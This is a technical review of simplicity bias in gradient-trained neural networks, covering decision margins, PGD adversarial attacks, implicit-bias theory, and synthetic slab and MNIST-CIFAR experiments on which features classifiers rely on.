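# Simplicity bias as a cause of small adversarial margins in trained classifiers

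## Margins, adversarial perturbations and the preference for simple features

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient methods to rely on simple predictive features before, or instead of, complex ones. A feature here is a coordinate or block of the input that can predict the label; in a photograph it is a property such as colour or shape. Researchers first used the bias to explain why networks do well on data outside their training set. In 2020 a group at Microsoft Research proposed that it might also explain why the same networks can change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Under this proposal, if a network sorts its inputs by one simple feature, and the classes lie close together along that feature, the surface dividing the classes runs close to the data and a small change can move an input across it.

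### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that assigns each input x to a class. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it usually computes a number f(x) and outputs its sign, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. The input margin of a data point is the distance from that point to the nearest point the classifier labels differently. The input margin of a dataset is the smallest margin of any point in it. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that if a dataset's input margin is γ, no perturbation smaller than γ can flip the predicted label of any of its points.

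The distance depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit on an image lets every pixel move by up to that amount at once. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the ℓ2 distance is |f(x)| divided by the Euclidean length of w, and the ℓ∞ distance is |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's entries.

Suppose a training set has two points, (0.1, 1) with label +1 and (−0.1, −1) with label −1. Either coordinate alone separates them, and all four classifiers below classify both points correctly.

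| Classifier f(x) | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| x₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1x₁ + x₂ | 1.005 | 0.92 |

For example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ equals 1.1 at the positive point (0.1, 1), so its ℓ2 margin there is 1.1/√2 ≈ 0.78 and its ℓ∞ margin is 1.1/2 = 0.55. Lowering both coordinates by 0.55 moves the point to (−0.45, 0.45), which is on the boundary. No classifier can have an ℓ2 margin above 1.005 on this data, because that is half the distance between the two points and their midpoint must get one label or the other. This upper limit is the available margin. The classifier that uses only x₁ makes no errors, but its ℓ2 margin is 0.1, about a tenth of the available margin.

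The formula does not hold for neural networks, because they are not linear. A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias if the result is positive, and zero otherwise. Its decision boundary consists of straight pieces joined at angles, and with enough units it can bend almost anywhere. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* that computing the input margin of such a function is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and that the margin is hard even to approximate. Elsayed and colleagues estimate it by treating the network as linear near each data point and applying the formula with the gradient of f in place of w. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well this linear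 approximation fits the network.

### Measuring fragility by attack

The more common approach is to attack the network with perturbations no larger than a budget ε, measured in a stated norm. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within that budget.

The standard search for that worst perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It needs the gradient of the loss L (the number that training tries to make small) with respect to the input. For an ℓ∞ budget each step is

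xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sgn(∇ₓL)).

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and moves every coordinate by α in whichever direction raises the loss. Π then moves any coordinate that has left the budget back to its edge. The attacker repeats both steps until the loss stops rising.

A successful attack proves that the input margin at that point is at most ε. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound, because a better search might succeed where an attack failed. Mądry and colleagues checked how loose the bound might be by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so it is unlikely, though still possible, that gradient search keeps missing a much stronger perturbation.

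In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues changed networks' predictions with imperceptible perturbations and called the perturbed inputs adversarial examples. Networks trained on different data also misclassified many of these examples. Defences have since made networks more robust, but less accurate on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates 98 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets an attack change each pixel by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. On average, the models classified 87.5% of unperturbed images and 53.4% of attacked images correctly. The most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.3%. All 98 had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed within a budget to raise the loss as far as possible.

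### Where the idea of simplicity bias came from

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples. Modern networks have far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the training set perfectly, including some that do terribly on new data. Training still tends to reach settings that do well on new data, and simplicity bias was first proposed to explain why.

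Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, so they learned the real patterns before memorizing the noise. To track complexity, the team measured the share of data points that had a differently classified point inside a small ℓ∞ box around them. This share rose during training and was higher for noisier data.

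By that measure, a simple function has few data points near its boundary. This is compatible with the idea that simplicity makes networks fragile, despite the apparent conflict, because Arpit and colleagues did not compare a network's boundary with the best one available on the same data. They compared stages of training, and they compared real data with noise.

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested how much of a network's early performance a linear classifier could explain. They measured how much information the network's predictions carry about the label, and how much of it remained once the linear classifier's predictions were known. On one CIFAR-10 task (the first five classes against the last five), the linear classifier accounted for 80% of this information at the point when the network first matched that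 classifier's performance. A random classifier equally informative about the label accounted for 31%. The network later learned more complex functions while retaining what the linear classifier explained. Nakkiran and colleagues note that even when the network's early predictions agree with the linear classifier's, its boundary may be very complex. The result is therefore only weak evidence about margins, which depend on where the boundary lies between data points.

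In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found a simplicity bias in untrained networks. They drew the weights of a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions appeared. The estimated probabilities ranged over some 39 orders of magnitude, and the frequent functions all had short descriptions. On this account, the simplicity bias of SGD comes mostly from the way parameters map to functions.

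All of this work was about generalization, and "simple" meant something different each time. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of explanations of generalization based on simplicity, concludes that they provide a notion of simplicity for individual models but do not prove that simplicity in that sense makes a model generalize.

### Why fragility is a puzzle

A separate line of theory gave reason to expect wide margins. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss and similar losses converges in direction to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. As the weights grow, the points nearest the boundary dominate the loss, and the updates become combinations of those points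 alone, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution.

In the two-point example, gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier 0.1x₁ + x₂, which has a margin of 1.005 and relies almost entirely on the wide coordinate. Convergence is slow because every update is a multiple of (0.1, 1). The component of the starting weights perpendicular to that direction therefore never changes, while the component along it grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

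Large margins also come with standard generalization guarantees, which *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines with the theorem to explain generalization. A maximum-margin classifier should resist perturbations too, but trained networks do not.

Part of the answer is that the theorem has a different meaning for networks than for linear classifiers. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Later work, which *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, covers other optimizers such as Adam. In these networks, training tends towards a KKT point of the problem of finding the smallest parameters, by Euclidean norm, that give every training point an output of at least 1 on the correct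 side. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be the optimum itself. For a linear classifier, output divided by the length of w is the distance to the boundary, so this margin in parameter space is the same as the input margin, but for a network the two are different quantities.

The margin in a hidden layer can also differ from the margin in the input. Suppose a hidden unit computes 10x₁. The unit's outputs for the two example points are +1 and −1, which gives a margin of 1 from a threshold at zero, but in the input the points are still only 0.1 from the boundary. Margins measured at the network's output are even less closely tied to distances in the input. Li and colleagues observe that doubling the last layer's weights changes the output margin without changing any predictions.

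Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the gap can be large. Their training points lie on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions and are nearly orthogonal. A robust ReLU network exists for such data, with one hidden unit per point that is active only for that point. Flipping any of this network's labels takes a perturbation proportional to √d. Yet in every one-hidden-layer network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a single vector flips every label when added to the negative points or subtracted from the positive ones. When the number of points grows in proportion to d, the length of that vector stays bounded while √d grows. The theorem requires fewer training points than dimensions, or at least that few points sit exactly at the parameter-space margin. In experiments, however, the same perturbation flipped almost all the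 labels in much larger training sets.

Even where the two kinds of margin agree, training may stop before the margin is close to its maximum. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed nearly the smallest possible case, two ReLU units and two training points on a line. Gradient descent approaches the largest possible input margin, but from almost every starting point the gap shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

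### The explanation as three links

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, offered a different way to reconcile good generalization with fragility. They first pinned down "simple": a feature is simpler the fewer straight pieces a boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. Their illustration is telling white swans from bears. Colour needs only a simple rule and fails only on polar bears, while shape works almost perfectly but needs a complicated one. The explanation then runs in three links:

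1. Training selects the simplest feature that predicts the label.
2. The network ignores the other predictive features.
3. The decision boundary therefore lies nearer the data than it need.

In the two-point example, x₂ was as simple as x₁, and gradient descent used it. If there were more data and the classes alternated along x₂, so that no single threshold separated them, the gaps between classes along x₂ would still be wide, but x₂ would no longer be a simple feature. A network that relied only on x₁ would have a margin of 0.1.

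Shah and colleagues built their own datasets so that they would know in advance how simple each feature was. They wrote that simplicity bias "could" explain adversarial vulnerability, and called its wider reach a conjecture.

Each step in the causal argument needs its own evidence. Showing that a network depends on the simplest feature does not explain why training produced that dependence. One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which the feature learned first lowers the loss so far that little gradient remains for learning the others. A network can also depend heavily on one feature without ignoring the rest. Showing that it ignores them requires redrawing all the other features at random and finding that the output does not change.

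The loss of margin is a separate claim, and establishing it requires comparing the network's input margin with the largest available margin. If the first coordinate of the example points is changed from ±0.1 to ±1, a classifier that uses only x₁ has an ℓ2 margin of 1 where 1.41 is available, but it loses no margin in ℓ∞. A small margin is also not enough to show simplicity bias, because Vardi and colleagues and Smorodinsky and colleagues both derived margins well below the largest available in settings with no designed contrast between simple and complex features. Natural photographs are harder to test because nobody has a list of their features to randomize one by one.

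## Datasets with known features, and which features networks use

Shah and colleagues built each input from features of known simplicity and predictive power. They could then randomize any feature and see whether a trained network's output changed.

### Building blocks

Each coordinate of a synthetic input is one of three kinds of block. The labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, and all values lie between −1 and 1.

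In a linear block, positive examples are distributed uniformly between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them.

A noisy linear block is the same except that a fraction p of the points is spread uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of label. A threshold at zero misclassifies half of these points, so the block's best possible accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% at the default p = 0.1. This description comes from the paper's main text and is the one to use when rebuilding the block, because the formula in the appendix swaps p and 1 − p.

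In a k-slab block, the two classes occupy k alternating intervals called slabs. With the default settings, neighbouring slabs are 0.2 apart and each slab is 2(1 − 0.1(k − 1))/k wide, which is 0.24 for k = 5.

| Block | Negative examples | Positive examples | Thresholds needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | −1 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| 3-slab | −0.27 to 0.27 | ±(0.47 to 1) | 2 |
| 5-slab | −0.12 to 0.12 and ±(0.76 to 1) | ±(0.32 to 0.56) | 4 |
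| 7-slab | −0.06 to 0.06 and ±(0.57 to 0.69) | ±(0.26 to 0.37) and ±(0.89 to 1) | 6 |

A threshold in the middle of any gap is 0.1 from the nearest points. This block margin is the same for every noiseless block, so no coordinate separates the classes more widely than another.

Shah and colleagues divided the points unevenly among the slabs so that the two classes have equal variance. The outermost pair gets a quarter of its class's points when k = 5 and an eighth when k = 7. The slabs are also symmetric about zero, so both classes have the same mean. A network therefore can't tell the classes apart by the coordinate's mean or variance and has to locate the slabs.

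On a single coordinate, each linear piece of a boundary is a threshold, so the simplicity of a block is the smallest number of thresholds needed to reach the best possible accuracy. The definition specifies the best possible accuracy because one threshold on a 5-slab coordinate can classify about 69% of points correctly, but reaching 100% takes four. Simplicity is separate from predictive power, since the noisy linear block is simpler than a 7-slab block but predicts the label less well.

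### From blocks to datasets

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMS-k | One linear coordinate | k-slab coordinates |
| Noisy LMS-k | One noisy linear coordinate | k-slab coordinates |
| MS-(5,7) | One 5-slab coordinate | 7-slab coordinates |
| MS-5 | None (all equally simple) | 5-slab coordinates |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit: 0 or 1 | Photograph: car or truck |

The synthetic datasets have 50 coordinates by default, so LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates. The generator draws each coordinate independently given the label. The training set has 50,000 examples for LMS-5 and 40,000 for LMS-7. Shah and colleagues also built LSN, a simplified variant, to prove a theorem about training, and AdvMS-(5,7), whose simple and complex slabs have gaps of different widths, to study adversarial training.

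Before training, a random rotation mixes the coordinates, so each coordinate the network receives combines all 50 features. The rotation preserves Euclidean distances and therefore ℓ2 margins, but it changes ℓ∞ distances, so an ℓ∞ margin computed in the original coordinates does not apply to the rotated data.

MNIST-CIFAR has the same structure with images. Each input stacks a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. The digits are padded and copied into three colour channels to match the photographs, so each stacked image is 64 by 32 pixels. There are 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Nobody has counted the linear pieces needed to tell cars from trucks, so ranking the digit as the simpler feature relies on an analogy with the slabs. The analogy is safe because a linear classifier can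 separate the two digits, and the photographs are clearly harder to separate.

### Redrawing features to test reliance

Call the features under test S and all the others Sᶜ. The test works as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. For each test input, keep the label and the features in Sᶜ, but replace the features in S with those of another test input chosen at random. With rotated data, make the replacement before applying the rotation.
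3. Run the trained network on the altered inputs and compare its outputs with the original ones.
4. Repeat with the roles of S and Sᶜ exchanged.

The replacement values come from real examples, so they are realistic, but they carry no information about the label. The test is also severe when S is a large group of features. All 49 slabs of a replacement come from one example, so they indicate the same class. Because half of the replacements come from the opposite class, those 49 features indicate the wrong label in about half the altered inputs, and only the remaining feature indicates the right one.

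Redrawing a feature is a more reliable way to test whether a network uses it than deleting it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that when the digit in a stacked image is blacked out, the network may still base its answer on the empty square, which looks more like a 1 than a 0.

Shah and colleagues compared the network's accuracy, AUC and logits before and after redrawing. Randomized accuracy is the share of altered inputs that the network still classifies correctly. Randomized AUC measures how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots, for every cut-off, the share of inputs scoring above it that are positive against the share of positives that score above it. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a ranking unrelated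 to the label gives about 0.5 when the classes are equal in size. Logits are the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities.

If a network depends only on S, redrawing S reduces accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and shuffles the logits between the classes, while redrawing Sᶜ changes none of the three.

Suppose an input has one linear coordinate x₁ and one 5-slab coordinate x₂. Let g(x₂) be +1 when x₂ lies in a positive slab and −1 when it lies in a negative one. Take the positive example (0.4, 0.44) and replace its second coordinate with 0.05, which lies in the middle negative slab. A classifier f = x₁ outputs 0.4 both times. A classifier f = x₁ + 0.5g(x₂) outputs 0.9 before the change and −0.1 after it, so its prediction flips. Over the whole dataset, four classifiers that all start at 100% accuracy give these results:

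| Classifier f(x) | Accuracy, x₁ redrawn | Accuracy, x₂ redrawn | Effect of redrawing x₂ on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 50% | 100% | None |
| x₁ + 0.05g(x₂) | 50% | 100% | Moves by 0.1 for half the inputs |
| x₁ + 0.5g(x₂) | 72% | 78% | Moves by 1 for half the inputs |
| g(x₂) | 100% | 50% | Changes sign for half the inputs |

The classifiers x₁ and x₁ + 0.05g(x₂) have the same accuracy because |x₁| is always at least 0.1, so the slab term is too small to change any prediction. They also have the same AUC when x₂ is redrawn, since every positive example still scores above every negative one. The weak dependence on x₂ is visible only in the logits, so a claim of extreme simplicity bias requires examining them. Shah and colleagues compared the distributions of logits rather than the change for each input. The distributions essentially overlapped, which rules out any sizeable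 dependence on the complex features, but a very weak one could have gone undetected.

### Networks trained on equally predictive features

Shah and colleagues trained one- and two-layer versions of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks (which read the coordinates as a sequence) on LMS-5 and MS-(5,7). On MNIST-CIFAR they used the standard image classifiers MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

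| Dataset | AUC, simplest feature redrawn | AUC, all other features redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMS-5 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks could learn the complex features. When the team removed the simplest feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using slabs. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the car and truck photographs alone. In a test with 249 complex features and one simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the simple feature. Its AUC was 1.0 when all 249 complex features were redrawn and 0.5 when only the simple one was.

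The result on MS-(5,7) is the most informative because it shows that the bias is not simply a preference for linear boundaries or for large inputs. In LMS-5, the linear coordinate is both simpler and larger than the slab coordinates, with an average squared value of 0.37 against 0.20. Its average also differs between the classes, so even a linear classifier can find it. The simpler coordinate has neither advantage in MS-(5,7), where the 5-slab and 7-slab coordinates have practically the same variance and each averages zero in both classes. Networks still used the 5-slab coordinate and ignored the 49 others.

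The image result held when Shah and colleagues used the digits 1 and 4 instead of 0 and 1, and airplanes and ships instead of cars and trucks. AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 when they resampled the digits and 1.00 when they resampled the photographs.

Others have since reproduced this result with different networks. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to 99.85% test accuracy. Redrawing the digits lowered accuracy to 48.05%, about chance, while redrawing the photographs did not change it.

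Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), applied a harsher version of the test to a four-layer fully connected network. It always replaced one half of the image with an example of the opposite class, rather than redrawing that half at random. Swapping the digits produced nearly 100% errors, and swapping the photographs changed nothing. The two strongest directions in the first layer's weights were digit detectors, with little weight on the photograph. A swap test shows which feature determines the prediction when the two conflict, but it does not by itself prove that the other feature has no influence, since x₁ + 0.05g(x₂) in the example above would produce the same errors as x₁.

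### Changing how the network is trained

Shah and colleagues then varied the training procedure to see whether a particular setting was responsible. They trained networks on LMS-7 and MS-(5,7) with every combination of three optimizers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp) and four activation functions (ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU and tanh). In all 24 cases, redrawing the simplest feature brought AUC to between 0.495 and 0.502, and redrawing the others had practically no effect.

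Further runs on LMS-7 gave the same pattern:

- Dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, made no difference at rates of 5% and 10%.
- Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, made no difference at either of two strengths.
- Two standard schemes for random initialization gave the same result, including when the team scaled the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10.
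- Reducing the input to two, five or ten coordinates, with between one and six slabs, also changed nothing.

Yunis also tested a newer optimizer, Muon, on MNIST-CIFAR, and the network still did not learn to use the photographs. Muon gives relatively more weight to the weaker directions in each update, which might have helped the network learn them.

The exception came from changing the initial weights. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on slabs alone, so that it classified perfectly without a linear coordinate. They then put a linear coordinate in place of one slab the network was not using, and continued training on the resulting LMS-7 data. They varied how much of the slab training the network started with by mixing its weights with random ones, where α is the share of slab-trained weights.

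With α below about a half, training ended with a network that used only the linear coordinate. With larger values, the network still relied somewhat on the slabs, though much less than at the start. Even at α = 1, when the starting network already classified the data perfectly, training added a dependence on the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happened because the loss was not yet zero at the start. A network that classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

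This experiment distinguishes what a network can represent from what training finds. The same architecture can represent a solution that uses slabs, and further training does not always remove that solution completely. Using this as a remedy would be difficult because the first stage requires data without the simple feature, which someone would have to identify and remove from natural images.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

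If all features predict the label perfectly, a network can ignore most of them without losing ordinary accuracy. In Shah and colleagues' noisy LMS-7, however, relying only on the linear coordinate does lower accuracy, because that coordinate allows only 95% and any of the 49 slab coordinates allows 100%.

They trained six fully connected networks, with one or two layers of 100 to 300 units. For each, they searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one that did best on validation data. Training ran for up to ten million updates. The selected networks had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Redrawing the noisy linear coordinate reduced accuracy to about 50%, so the slabs contributed nothing measurable. The same architectures reached about 100% with that coordinate removed.

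Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the linear coordinate allows. The networks had memorized most of the ambiguous training points instead of finding one of the 49 features that would have classified them correctly, so their fit to these points did not carry over to new data. The search did not cover every way of running SGD, and Shah and colleagues say that it does not show that tuning cannot solve the problem.

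Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on MNIST-CIFAR and two similar datasets. The digit in the upper half matched the label in only 99% or 95% of training images, while the more complex lower half always matched. The networks learned the lower half well, including the photographs.

The two results look contradictory, since a digit that is right 95% of the time is about as accurate as the noisy linear coordinate. But the simple feature fails differently in the two datasets. In noisy LMS-7, the misleading points lie within 0.1 of the threshold, where the coordinate gives only a weak signal. In the stacked images, a misleading example has a clear digit of the wrong class, so a network that relies on digits makes a confident error with a high loss. The architectures and the complex features also differ, and neither team varied these factors one at a time,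 so it is uncertain which difference matters most.

### Other definitions of simplicity

Counting linear pieces works for slabs but is hard to apply to photographs. Other definitions of simplicity are easier to measure, and some lead to different predictions about when a network will use a complex feature.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by description length. Imagine sending somebody the labels of N examples whose inputs they already have. The sender first describes a model, at a cost of L bits, and then corrects its uncertainty about each label, at an average cost of D bits per example beyond what the best possible predictor would need. The total is

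L + N·D.

A simple feature gives a model with low L. A more complex but more predictive feature gives a higher L and a lower D. The complex model becomes cheaper overall once

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

If it costs 5,000 bits more to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 50,000 examples.

To estimate L for a feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label. They used growing training sets and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They measured each feature separately and then predicted from these measurements the training-set size at which networks would switch between features when several were present. The definition would be circular if they had used it only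 to explain which feature a network learns first.

The networks were trained to classify images of coloured digits as below or above 5. Colour was an easy but less reliable clue, and a strip of pixels at the edge carried patterns that were highly predictive but had to be memorized. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape in one version of the task, and from shape to the memorized patterns in another. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a switch at a single training-set size.

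When the simple and complex features in Shah and colleagues' data both predict the label perfectly, D is zero for both and the formula's denominator is zero. The simple feature then needs fewer bits at every training-set size, so more data should never produce a switch. In noisy LMS-7, one example in ten has a linear coordinate that reveals nothing about the label, which adds an average of 0.1 bits per example. With 40,000 examples, a slab-based model would need 4,000 fewer bits to encode the labels. The theory is compatible with the networks' failure to switch only if learning a 7-slab feature takes at least 4,000 more bits than learning the linear one. That is plausible, because a network that has learned nothing uses about one bit per label, and would use 4,000 bits if it needed some 4,000 examples to find the slabs. However, Marty and colleagues tested coloured digits and did not measure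 how many bits it takes to learn slabs.

Hermann and colleagues proposed the term availability for how easily a network can extract and use a feature. Shrinking the linear coordinate a hundredfold would make it less available, because gradient descent would learn it more slowly, but it would still need only one threshold. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) surveys several further definitions, including low frequency, the number of parameters a network needs to learn the feature, and how well a linear classifier can read the feature out of an untrained network. Paren expects most of them to agree except on specially constructed functions.

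Zhang and colleagues measure the simplicity of a whole network rather than a single feature. They fit a polynomial to the network's output along straight lines between data points, then average the degrees of the polynomial's terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients. This "effective degree" broadly agrees with the count of thresholds on slab data, because a polynomial that changes sign k − 1 times has degree at least k − 1. Penalizing high effective degree during training left the network's dependence on digits in MNIST-CIFAR unchanged, as expected from a method that rewards simplicity. Accuracy was 47.95% with the digits redrawn and 99.90% with the photographs redrawn.

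### Parity features in MLPs and transformers

Paren tested features whose availability and accuracy he could set independently. Each feature is a string of d bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about the value, so longer strings are much harder to learn. To make a feature less predictive, Paren flipped its value at random in a chosen share of examples. He compared plain fully connected networks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with small transformers of the kind used in language models.

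Each input contained two features, one of 8 bits that was right 85% of the time and another of 6 to 12 bits whose accuracy varied. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more accurate feature in every case. They did so less reliably with fewer examples. This fits the idea that when one feature is more predictive than the other, which one a network uses depends on the amount of data.

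A harder experiment combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one difficult feature that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted about 99.9% of the training labels but had trouble using the difficult feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the easy features had only two bits each, the trouble began once the difficult feature had 14 bits. As in noisy LMS-7, the networks memorized examples that they could have classified with a better feature.

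When every training step used new examples, which made memorization impossible, the MLPs consistently improved but the transformers often did worse. In Paren's other experiments, transformers also performed better with noisy labels and MLPs with long strings, and larger training sets widened the gap. He attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and were trained with a different learning rate and more regularization.

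These experiments show that networks do not always stay with the more available feature when a better one exists. They are consistent with the results on LMS-5 and MS-(5,7), where all the features are equally accurate, so the network has no error to correct by learning another one. Paren mainly measured test accuracy, which cannot show whether the features the network does not need have any effect on its output.

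### Features present in the hidden layers but unused

Redrawing a feature tests only its effect on the network's output. The hidden layers may still contain information about a feature that the last layer ignores. This information does not widen the input margin, which depends only on the output, but it could make the problem easier to fix. If the hidden layers already contain the complex feature, retraining the last layer might be enough to use it.

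Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on three sets of stacked images. The upper half was always a digit, 0 or 1. Depending on the set, the lower half was another digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (a coat or a dress) or a CIFAR-10 photograph (a car or a truck). They trained a ResNet-20 on images in which both halves predicted the label perfectly, then tested it on all four combinations of upper and lower half, with the lower half determining the correct answer. On the mismatched combinations its accuracy was 0%, because it always followed the upper digit.

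They next trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the lower half from the outputs of the final convolutional layer, using separate images in which all four combinations were equally common. The new classifier was highly accurate for the lower digits and the clothing, so the network had learned to represent these features even though its own output did not depend on them. For the photographs, the classifier was highly accurate only when the upper digit had been wrong in 1% or 5% of the training images. In those cases it came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the lower half alone.

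A gap between what a network had learned and how it classified images also appeared on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on images in which the background always matched the type of bird. When backgrounds and birds no longer matched, the network classified only 38.4% of the worst-affected group correctly. With a plain grey background the figure was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. This is not extreme simplicity bias, since the output depends on the bird when no misleading background is present. Much of the network's ability to recognize birds may also have come from its earlier training on ImageNet.

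Retraining the last layer requires examples in which the simple feature fails to predict the label. When the correlation is perfect, the original training set contains none, so someone has to collect them. Retraining also works only if the hidden layers represent the complex feature, and the evidence that they do for MNIST-CIFAR is weak. Yunis trained a series of networks on MNIST-CIFAR, each time blocking the strongest weight directions of the earlier ones to make later networks use features other than the digits. He then trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks together. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 65.1% (±0.5) with networks from early in the series, which relied on digits, and 69.3% (±3.9) with later ones.

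Some information about the photograph therefore reaches the middle layers even when the output doesn't depend on it. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the classifier had nearly the capacity of the original network and could have done some of the learning itself. The difference between early and late networks is also about as large as the uncertainty in the later figure. A comparison with untrained networks would help, since even random layers pass on some of the information in an image.

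## Why gradient training stops at the simple feature

An explanation of these results must cover both why a network learns the simple feature first and why it does not then learn the others. Most of the theory concerns networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature and one or more nonlinear ones.

### A proof with one linear and one slab coordinate

Shah and colleagues proved that a network ignores a slab in LSN (linear, slab, noise), a simplified form of their LMS data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d coordinates:

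- x₁ = y (linear)
- x₂ = ε(y + 1)/2, where ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability (3-slab)
- x₃ to x_d are independent standard Gaussian noise

The second coordinate is 0 for every negative example and either +1 or −1 for a positive one. It is a 3-slab feature whose slabs have shrunk to points. The first and second coordinates each predict the label perfectly on their own.

The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units without biases. The output weights vⱼ are fixed at ±1/√k, and the input weights wⱼ are trained from small random values. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). It decreases linearly until y·f(x) reaches 1 and is zero after that, so all examples with y·f(x) below 1 have equal weight in the gradient.

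Each step of gradient descent therefore adds ηv times an average to a hidden unit's weights, where η is the step size. The average is of y·x over the batch, with examples that leave the unit off counted as zero. Consider a unit with positive v that is on for positive examples and off for negative ones. About a quarter of the batch has (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1) and another quarter has (1, −1), so the average over the first two coordinates is

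¼(1, 1) + ¼(1, −1) = (½, 0).

The linear weight grows by ηv/2, while the slab weight stays the same because the contributions from the two kinds of positive example cancel. A unit with negative v that is on only for negative examples also gets an average of (½, 0), so its linear weight becomes more negative at the same rate.

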